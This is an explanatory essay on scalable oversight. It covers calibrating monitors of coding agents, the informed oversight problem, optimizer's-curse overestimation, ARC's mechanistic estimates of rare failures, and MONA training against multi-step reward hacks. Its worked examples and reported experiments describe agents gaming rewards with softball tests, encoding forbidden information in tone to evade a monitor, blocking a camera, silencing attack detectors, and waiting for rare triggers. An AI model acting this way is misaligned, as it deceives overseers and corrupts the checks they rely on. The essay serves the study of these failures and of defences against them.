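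StopLoss similarly set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, based on 90 earlier successes. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although its AUROC was almost the same on both. Runs on Pro were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. But a successful run of median length had only one more check on Pro than on Verified (four versus three), so the monitor's scores had probably shifted as well.

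Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that recalibrating the forecast for each step of a run does not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run. Suppose a run succeeds only if all ten of its steps do, and each step is correctly forecast to have a 90% chance of success. With these same step forecasts, the run succeeds 35% of the time if errors are independent, 90% of the time if all ten steps always fail together, and never if no two steps ever fail in the same run. Lin and colleagues also found that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late in the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead calibrates one forecast for the whole run, using the probabilities the agent gave to its own words at every step.

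A less formal way to recalibrate a model is to tell it about its own failures. When Barkan and colleagues did this, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others did not change. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own forecasts, so the poor choices came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

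## Why supervisors mispredict agents that know more or search more

Recalibration assumes that new errors will resemble old ones. This assumption can fail if the agent knows something relevant that the supervisor does not, or if it compares so many options that it finds one the supervisor happens to overrate. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked when a supervisor's judgement is good enough to train an agent on. He called this condition "adequate oversight".

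In Christiano's setup, the supervisor estimates U, the intended value of an action, and this forecast is itself the reward. The agent chooses the action it expects to get the highest estimate. F − R is therefore always zero, and the error that matters is F − U.

### When the supervisor knows everything the agent knows

Write A for the agent's information and S for the supervisor's. The supervisor's forecast for an action a is F(a) = E[U(a) | S]. The agent may not know what that forecast will be, so it maximises its own expectation of it, E[F(a) | A]. If S includes everything in A, and both started from the same prior (the same probabilities before any evidence), then the law of iterated expectations gives

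E[ E[U(a) | S] | A ] = E[U(a) | A]

The agent's best guess of the forecast is therefore its best guess of the value, and the action it expects to please the supervisor most is also the one it expects to be best.

Suppose the agent can submit a cautious patch worth 0.7, or an ambitious one worth 1 if the project uses a recent version of a certain library and 0 otherwise. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance the version is recent, and knows the supervisor will check. It expects the ambitious patch to be rated 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is also what it thinks the patch is worth, so it submits the cautious one. A supervisor with more information than the agent can still make mistakes, but the agent cannot predict their direction and so cannot exploit them.

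Now suppose that only the agent knows the version. From experience with other projects, the supervisor puts the chance of a recent version at 80% and rates the ambitious patch at 0.8. The agent submits this patch every time, even when it knows the patch will fail. The forecasts are still right on average, because 80% of the patches work. But the average value is only 0.8, while an agent that acted on its knowledge would have achieved 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. The forecasts become too high on average when the agent can cause the hidden defect, not just know about it.

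The assumption that the supervisor and the agent share a prior also matters. If both see the same evidence but the supervisor is more optimistic about the library, the agent can predict that optimism and choose the ambitious patch because of it.

### Thoughts that the supervisor does not have

The law of iterated expectations assumes that anyone who knows a set of facts knows everything that follows from them. Real agents and supervisors have to work out these consequences, and may find different ones. An agent can therefore find an argument that the supervisor misses, even if the supervisor is more capable overall.

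jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent has to fill in part of the grid, and its answer is good if someone could complete the rest. The agent solves the whole puzzle and submits a part of its solution. The supervisor is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's entries, so it cannot easily tell whether these entries lead anywhere. This is a different difficulty from the computational limits of one-pass critics, because a supervisor that reasons for longer than the agent can still miss the particular thought that the agent had.

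Another of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a string is valuable if it is the function's output for some input that begins with 111. The agent can pick such an input and compute the output. The supervisor sees only the output and has no good way to rate it.

In this case the agent could submit the input as proof. The reverse case is harder. If strings of this kind are harmful, the agent should produce a random string instead, but the supervisor cannot tell the two apart. Similarly, if the supervisor cannot tell which pictures contain a hidden message, it has to give them all the same rating, so it either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward those without. One could require the agent to generate its string by a provably random procedure, but most useful work cannot be done at random.

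### Original art and plagiarism

Christiano called the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. The problem is how a supervisor can learn enough about the way an agent produced an action to judge that action. In the standard example, an agent paints pictures and the supervisor wants original work.

Suppose a picture's value is its quality if it is original and 0 if it is copied. The agent's original pictures have a quality of 0.6. Because it has learned from millions of images, it can also adapt a little-known painting into a picture with a quality of 0.9. The supervisor doesn't recognise the source and believes that 5% of pictures are copies, so it forecasts a value of 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86 for the adapted picture and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for an original one. Training on these forecasts favours the adapted picture, even though its actual value is 0.

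The supervisor may later discover that most of the best-looking pictures are copies. If it then assumes that 60% of them are, its forecast for a picture of quality 0.9 drops to 0.36. The agent no longer gains by copying, but an original of the same quality would also get 0.36, because changing the average forecast doesn't help the supervisor tell originals from copies.

A supervisor could catch close copies by comparing each picture with known paintings, but would have to check every painting the agent might know, while the agent only needs to know the one it copies. It would be much easier to find out which works the agent used, and a log could list them if the agent looked them up in an external memory. If the agent memorised them during training, the information is spread over the network's weights, and no comparable log exists.

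An agent that defends a computer system might get a high rating if its supervisor sees no sign of an attack. The agent can earn that rating by stopping attacks or by keeping the supervisor's detector from noticing them. The supervisor may see every bit the agent sends over the network and still not know what the bits will do.

Christiano objected to having the supervisor give a low rating to anything it does not understand, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A supervisor that rejects all such actions loses much of the benefit of a more knowledgeable agent, and other developers may not be so careful. The rule is also difficult to apply, because every action has some consequences that nobody has thought about. If the supervisor also accepts actions because similar ones have worked before, the problem returns, since an action that silenced the attack detector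 would look like one that worked.

### Choosing the plan with the highest forecast

A supervisor can also overestimate the chosen action when the agent knows nothing the supervisor doesn't. Suppose the supervisor scores 100 plans, each truly worth 0.5, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest forecast will be forecast at about 0.75 but still deliver 0.5. This happens even if nobody tries to deceive the supervisor, because choosing the highest forecast also tends to choose the largest positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

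The overestimate grows with the number of plans, and it persists even when some plans really are better than others. In the last two columns of this table, the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5.

| Plans compared | Highest forecast, equal plans | Value delivered | Highest forecast, varied plans | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
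| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

When plans vary, searching more is worthwhile, but only half of the apparent gain is real. An error of 0.1 is also fairly small by current standards. Shan and colleagues' generative critic was typically off by about 0.2 on familiar problems, although any error shared equally by all candidates does not affect which one wins.

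If the supervisor knows how large its errors are, it can correct for this. With varied plans, it should halve the distance between each forecast and 0.5, because half of the variance in the forecasts comes from errors. A forecast of 0.85 becomes 0.68, which is the average true value of plans with that forecast. The corrected forecast is the expected value given everything the supervisor knows, so choosing the highest one no longer causes an overestimate. The original forecasts were unbiased in a weaker sense, because their errors averaged zero across plans with the same true value but not across plans with the same high forecast.

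This correction relies on the errors being known and well-behaved. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a feature that makes the supervisor overrate it by 1. A test on 100 random plans has a 90% chance of including no such plan, and even in a much larger test, the feature raises the supervisor's average error by only 0.001. An agent that compares 10 plans will encounter one about 1% of the time, but an agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find several, and one of them will usually have the highest forecast. A supervisor that was accurate for a weak agent can therefore be badly wrong about a stronger one that searches more, even on the same tasks. Training is also a search of this kind when the agent is trained to get high forecasts.

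### Beliefs about what the supervisor cannot see

A supervisor often sees only part of what happened, so its forecast depends on assumptions about the rest. Suppose a coding agent's log ends with a message that all tests passed but does not list which tests ran. Patches succeed 95% of the time if the agent ran every test and 40% of the time if it skipped the failing ones. The supervisor thinks there is a 90% chance that every test ran, so it forecasts a success rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. This is correct for the agents it has seen before. A new agent that always skips failing tests produces the same log, so the supervisor makes the same forecast, but the agent's patches succeed only 40% of the time.

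*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case of this error. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. In some videos the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the viewers gave it good ratings. Someone who knew what the viewers believed could have correctly taken these ratings as evidence that people like it when the hand grasps the ball.

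Lang and Forré turn this idea into a mathematical model. A run has certain features, and the supervisor gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The intended value is the sum of each weight times the actual amount of the feature. The rating uses the amount that the supervisor believes is present:

rating − value = sum of weight × (believed amount − actual amount)

One of their examples has four pieces of code and four features. They do not specify the weights, so suppose they are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The table shows what the supervisor believes about each piece, and about a fifth that Lang and Forré add later.

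| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E (added later) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Code D contains a vulnerability that the supervisor missed, so its value is −5 + 3 = −2, not 3. Suppose a developer tries to work out the weights from the ratings of A to D. The rating of D gives a weight of 3 for validity, and the ratings of A and B then give −2 for a syntax error and 1 for simplicity. None of these ratings depends on the weight for vulnerabilities, so +5 fits them as well as −5. An agent trained with a weight of +5 would insert vulnerabilities on purpose.

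The supervisor does notice the vulnerability in E, so the developer can infer from its rating of −2 that the missing weight is −5, and then correct the rating of D. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the values of all possible runs if the supervisor's beliefs about the observed runs cover enough different combinations of features, even if the supervisor is wrong about some runs.

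However, the developer has to know that D is unsafe and that the supervisor believes it is safe. This requires a way to detect the vulnerability, which the supervisor lacked. Lang and Forré suggest building the model of the supervisor's beliefs from the internal features of a large AI model. This belief model would not have to match the supervisor's real concepts exactly, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no weight undetermined. They have not tested this proposal experimentally.

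### Rare events

Even a supervisor that sees everything in a run learns nothing about events that never occurred in the runs it has seen. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on almost every run, but one run in 100,000 causes damage worth −1,000,000. The expected reward is about −9. In 10,000 test runs, there is a 90% chance that no damage occurs, which makes the average reward 1. If the damage occurs once, the average is −99, which is also far from −9. A value model trained on these runs would have the same problem, because it would see the damage once or not at all.

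If an agent completes ten thousand runs without causing damage, a supervisor can be 95% confident only that it causes damage in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. Even at a much lower rate, an agent with a million users could cause damage every day.

The rate can also rise after testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that point to that year may be extremely rare during testing but will be common in 2032.

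### Access to the agent's reasoning

One remedy for the supervisor's ignorance is to let it see the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. If the supervisor learns everything the agent considered, S includes A again and the law of iterated expectations applies. In the art example, the supervisor would see that the agent had a particular painting in mind.

As jessicat points out, the supervisor then has to understand how the agent thinks. A language model's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may omit things that affected the result and exist only as numbers inside the network. Even a complete transcript doesn't help much if the supervisor can't see what is wrong with it. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, supervisors shown an unfinished run were often no better than chance at predicting whether it would succeed.

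Studying the agent's internals for every action would also take a lot of computation. Christiano suggested reducing this with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. If judging an action takes ten times as much computation as the action itself, the supervisor would judge fewer than one action in ten. This works only if the agent can learn what the supervisor wants from a few judgements.

A more fundamental objection is that the agent may never think about misleading anyone. During training, it might happen to reason about an unrelated topic in a way that causes the supervisor to rate it too highly. The high rating reinforces that way of thinking, which becomes more common. Because the search for the supervisor's weakness happened through training, a supervisor that checks the agent's thoughts for a plan to deceive it will not find one.

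Supervisors could respond by examining the agent repeatedly during training and going back to the last version they could judge reliably. This relies on the agent changing gradually and on supervisors recognising when their own judgement has started to fail.

### A supervisor that knows what the agent knows

Christiano later tried to define what it would mean for a supervisor to know everything useful that an agent knows, and called this property ascription universality. The definition compares a question-answering system, here the supervisor, with any computation, here the agent. We can find out the supervisor's beliefs by asking it, but the agent may not answer questions, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to it based on how it works. For example, one could interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about each position. There may be many reasonable interpretations,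 and the supervisor's beliefs have to be at least as good as those ascribed to the agent under any of them.

It would be too much to demand that the supervisor's estimate is always closer to the truth, because even a poorly informed agent sometimes makes a lucky guess. Christiano instead asks whose estimate a third party would trust. Let Eₛ be the supervisor's expectation and E the expectation of this third party, the judge. The supervisor's beliefs dominate the agent's if

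E[X | Φ] = E[ Eₛ[X] | Φ ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose X is 1 if a patch works and 0 otherwise. The supervisor puts the chance at 90%, and the beliefs ascribed to the agent imply 20%. If the supervisor's beliefs dominate, a judge who hears both numbers will still expect 90%. A judge who would lower the estimate to 50% thinks that the agent knows something the supervisor does not.

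No fixed supervisor can dominate agents of every size, so the definition allows the supervisor to grow with the agent. A supervisor is universal if it dominates every computation when it has slightly more computing power than that computation uses. In the plagiarism example, if the agent's network contains a link between the new picture and an old one, a universal supervisor would know about it too.

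Whether a supervisor meets the definition of universal depends on the judge, so a developer may consider a supervisor universal while a user who knows more about some subject does not. Christiano thought the judge's confidence was still worth having, because it would remove the reason to expect that the agent can trick the supervisor. But if a developer tries many agents, one may trick the supervisor by luck. The supervisor would then have to dominate the whole selection process, not just the selected agent.

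The definition is also incomplete, since Christiano did not formally specify which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. Nobody knows whether any practical system meets it. The candidates included large teams of people who split a question into parts, and debates between AI systems, but Christiano expected no practical version to be universal without further mechanisms. The hardest agents to match may be those found by a long search for programs that happen to work. Their methods can be reliable for reasons nobody knows, and the supervisor has to reach the same conclusions as the agent.

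### Estimates from the network's weights

ARC is trying to avoid the limits of test runs with what it calls mechanistic estimates, which calculate a network's average behavior from its weights, the numbers set by training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. The usual estimate of the average output is 1, which assumes that the other inputs are similar. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and an analysis of the network's structure suggests an average of 0. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, which raises the average to 0.0001. If the true average is 1, there must be a reason for it in the network, but the estimator can't use that reason until it is supplied.

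This makes sense if the network might behave well only on the inputs that people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network. Knowing the structure can also make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. ARC considers a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and then multiply them.

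ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. If so, someone with such an explanation could, for example, estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play.

ARC's main success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights, given random inputs from a normal distribution.

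A single unit shows why calculating an average output can be faster than sampling. The usual unit in these networks leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If its input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Estimating this average from 100 sampled inputs would give a standard error of 0.058, and even 10,000 inputs would leave a standard error of 0.006.

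For a whole network, the algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the numbers in each layer in turn, up to the output. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which include the mean, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from normal. Including higher-order terms takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate if the layers are wide enough.

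Most of the results are for networks with 256 units per layer. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs. With two hidden layers, their best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers a different type of unit from most of the experiments.

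The method was especially good at estimating rare events. One test, with four hidden layers, estimated the probability that a unit's input would exceed a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000.

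These advantages are in the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains.

### From random networks to trained agents

A network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 330,000 weights, while the agent in Shan and colleagues' study had 8 billion parameters. The agent was also trained, which gives its weights a structure that random weights lack. This structure can make some of the higher-order terms that the algorithm leaves out important. ARC hopes to solve this by recording new structure as it appears during training and passing it to the estimator as "advice".

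This has not worked yet for an ordinary trained network. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random. In 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve its methods and described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest started with random networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which existing methods have trouble.

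ARC has also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. Hilton described experiments on models with one to four layers in which a method based on ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling picks inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then weights the results to correct for that choice.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at ARC, gives a reason for watching the whole training process. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched its structure develop might still be able to explain it. The overview also says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of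 turning structure into advice.

Real inputs also cause problems because their properties may be correlated. Suppose a model causes harm only if a request has three unusual properties, each of which appears in 2 of 10,000 logged requests. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three appearing together is 8 in a trillion. But people who write requests with one of these properties may be much more likely to include the others, and the model's weights may not contain any information about that. ARC's overview accepts that facts about users have to come from data, and proposes to analyze only the model mechanistically.

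An agent could also wait for a signal before causing harm, and choose one that no test would include, such as the prime factors of a number that is still too large to factor. Even a correct estimate of the probability of harm on today's inputs would then be practically zero.

Finally, estimating how often catastrophes will happen requires a way to recognise one. ARC suggests that a group of AI models could examine each output, but notes that a more capable agent might find ways to fool them, which is the informed oversight problem again. If it did, even an accurate estimate would give the probability that the models object, not the probability of a catastrophe. ARC proposes detecting when an output looks good for unusual reasons, but according to the overview, nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

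Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, writes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem by running it, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Without an explanation of how the model works, it is hard to know which changes in the inputs would make it fail. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He also sees a significant chance that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

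## Training an agent on the supervisor's forecast

A developer can check most of the forecasts described so far after the run. If a supervisor overrates short patches by 0.1, graded runs will reveal the error and recalibration can remove it. In Christiano's setup the forecast is the reward, so there is nothing to check it against. An agent trained on a forecast with this error also learns to write shorter patches.

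Some researchers accept this risk because rewards based on real outcomes can teach the agent a reward hack spread over so many steps that nobody notices it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this case, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

### Two training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

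r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is, as before, the value of the next situation. Under MONA, it learns to maximize

r(s, a) + F(s, a)

where F is the supervisor's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The supervisor has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues cut each run into single steps, add the supervisor's approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual training update as if every step were a complete run. Earlier actions then get no credit for later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the supervisor approves of their first steps in advance.

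### A two-step reward hack

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a problem and then writes a program, whose reward is the share of those tests it passes. A language model rates the tests for correctness, and this rating counts a tenth as much as the program's reward. The agent can write either thorough tests, 60% of which its best program would pass, or "softball" tests that almost any program would pass. The ratings in this example are made up, but the weights come from Farquhar and colleagues.

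| | Thorough tests | Softball tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests, times 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for the first step in ordinary training | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Credit for the first step under MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces softball tests because they make the second step easier. Softball tests would still have the higher total, 1.8 against 1.5, if the rating were given its full weight. MONA compares only the ratings, so it reinforces thorough tests even if the supervisor has never thought of softball tests as a trick. The rating is the approval in this example, because tests matter only for what comes later.

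The result depends on that small difference in the ratings. If both kinds of test got the same rating, MONA would not push the agent toward either, and the agent would keep its existing habits. If softball tests got a higher rating, perhaps because simple tests contain fewer mistakes, MONA would reinforce them too. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the researchers, said he thought the rating model in their experiment probably gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not test a rating based on correctness alone.

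### Three experiments

The first experiment was a full version of this coding task. The agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. It trained on 649 short Python problems and wrote ten tests for each. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true.

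Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training led to a higher measured reward than MONA, but its agents wrote programs that did worse on good tests the agents never saw. These agents often wrote tests that all had the same correct answer. For a function that counts items in a list, for example, every test might use an empty list, so a program that always returns 0 would pass.

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. Some agents wrote programs with a separate case for each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. They argue that such hacks are easier to catch, since a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the supervisor. A developer can also make the steps small enough for the supervisor to judge reliably.

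In the second experiment, the agent reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

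Agents trained the ordinary way scored well above 0.4, although their average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality, and the summary described the same finances more critically for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. Agents trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change barely affected their scores. Each method had five training runs.

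The third experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box falling in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. For the approval, the researchers calculated the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, and in some tests they added random noise to the function's values.

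This set-up let them vary how many future steps training takes into account. The agent did not hack when training used one step, which is MONA, but hacking became more common with more steps. Noisier approval made the agent worse at the task, and it then needed a longer horizon to do well. It also needed a longer horizon to solve the task without any approval. Longer horizons were safe in a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. However, a developer would not usually know how many steps a hack requires.

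The researchers repeated the grid experiment with a neural network. Ordinary training produced the hack in two of three runs. When they started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep the agent from finding it.

### Approval from a trained model

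The approval in the grid experiment came from a known good policy, which a real supervisor would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that policy with a trained forecast. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent would do the task as intended, and another estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

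| | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the published figures but don't independently replicate them. The last row is new but provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. The hack requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that rarely manages one box would hardly ever hack. Longer training could make the agent better at the task, at hacking, or at both. The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognized.

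### The same best policy by another route

As Farquhar and colleagues note, Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. The mathematical part of this objection uses the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)]

V\* is the value of a situation under the best possible policy. If the approval F(s, a) equals E[V\*(s′)], then MONA's objective is Q\*, and the best action is the same as in ordinary training. In the coding example, a supervisor who correctly forecast the program's reward and added it to the rating would give 0.69 to thorough tests and 1.08 to softball tests, as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result but present it as an advantage, because myopic training can then find the best policy if the approval is good enough.

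The equivalence also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be the total that MONA pays for an action. Ordinary training without discounting has the same best policy if its reward is

M(s, a) − max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the agent's possible next actions. In the example, thorough tests would earn 0.09 − 0.60 = −0.51 and softball tests 0.08 − 1.00 = −0.92. The program still earns 0.60 or 1.00, so the totals are 0.09 and 0.08. The new reward charges the agent in advance for whatever the next step will pay.

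So for any preference between actions that MONA can teach, there is an ordinary reward that can teach it too. But to write that reward, a developer would have to know how much the agent can later gain from overly easy tests. With MONA, the developer doesn't need to know this, because the first step isn't rewarded for the later gain.

The other part of the objection is that imagined consequences can mislead a supervisor. Filan retells Ngo's example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The supervisor reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue, including some pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined propaganda is persuasive, or if the supervisor expects the book to sell well, they rate the first paragraph highly. Training then reinforces a long-term plan to manipulate readers, even though it optimizes only one step ahead.

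Myopic training also does not guarantee that the agent plans only one step ahead. If the supervisor rewards actions for their expected long-term results, an agent that can predict those results will be better at choosing actions the supervisor likes. The agent may also have goals that did not come from this training.

### Whose forecast counts

Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be the best one under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. In ordinary training, foresight comes from the rewards the agent has received, including rewards from tricks that nobody anticipated, whereas under MONA it comes from the supervisor. If the supervisor can't foresee a trick, the first step towards it earns no extra approval, and the agent could usually earn more approval by spending the effort on something else.

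Filan replied with an example that requires no plan. An agent that develops chemicals happens to make one that would leave the supervisor slightly dazed and agreeable. The supervisor imagines taking it, foresees being pleased, and so approves of the result. Each small step toward a stronger version then earns more approval. Lindner could give no reason why this would be impossible, but described it as a case where the future reward had leaked into the approval.

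Whether approval prevents a hack therefore depends on what the supervisor foresees:

- If the supervisor does not foresee that the action will lead to a high reward, the hack gets no extra approval.
- If the supervisor foresees the high reward and understands how the agent will get it, the supervisor can disapprove.
- If the supervisor foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it, the hack gets approval.

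Lindner expected the last case to be rare when a person thinks an action through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. In the loan task, traders might notice that the summaries reveal nationality and correctly bet on a high reward, but the supervisor would not learn why from the market price.

A loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the problem. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward as the approval, instead of asking a language model to rate the summary. Training was still myopic, and the agent could no longer cooperate with its later self. But it soon learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the fixed copy, and the hack returned. This approval was probably a better forecast of the reward R than the language model's rating, and it failed for that reason.

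Most of the trained forecasters in earlier sections would have the same weakness, because they predict the reward regardless of how the agent earns it. If a value model's training runs include successful hacks, a more accurate model will score the first steps of those hacks higher.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming the approval from safest to least safe.

| Basis of the approval | What it can reinforce |
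|---|---|
| How well the supervisor expects to finish the task after this step | Only steps that the supervisor could use |
| How useful the supervisor expects the step to be to the agent | Steps whose purpose the supervisor can see |
| The same judgments by a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster notices but does not report |
| The result when the supervisor finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that the supervisor completes without realizing it |
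| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training reinforces |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The loan experiment with the fixed decision-maker supports ranking the fourth option lower. The rest of the ranking is based on argument, and they left testing it in a realistic setting to later work.

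### Good plans that the supervisor cannot foresee

Christiano objects that rejecting whatever the supervisor does not understand blocks some good plans, and this applies to MONA too. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.6 and the supervisor forecasts this correctly, while an unusual plan is worth 0.9 but the supervisor forecasts only 0.4. MONA trains the agent to choose the familiar plan, which is worth 0.3 less. Ordinary training would find the better plan if the reward were reliable.

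The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move. Filan considers it a poor example, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a supervisor only has to recognize a good move, not invent it. Some of the openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, since people may see their point only after about ten more moves.

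A supervisor can still train an agent that is better than the supervisor. If the approval is the value function of an expert's policy, and training works perfectly, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's. This is because the agent always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's choice is one of the options. The guarantee applies to the reward R, not the intended value U, and it doesn't determine how large the improvement will be. Lindner expects a large improvement because research proposals are much easier to judge than to come up with. Filan suggested measuring the improvement by training a Go program on a strong amateur's value function and seeing how far it could surpass that amateur.

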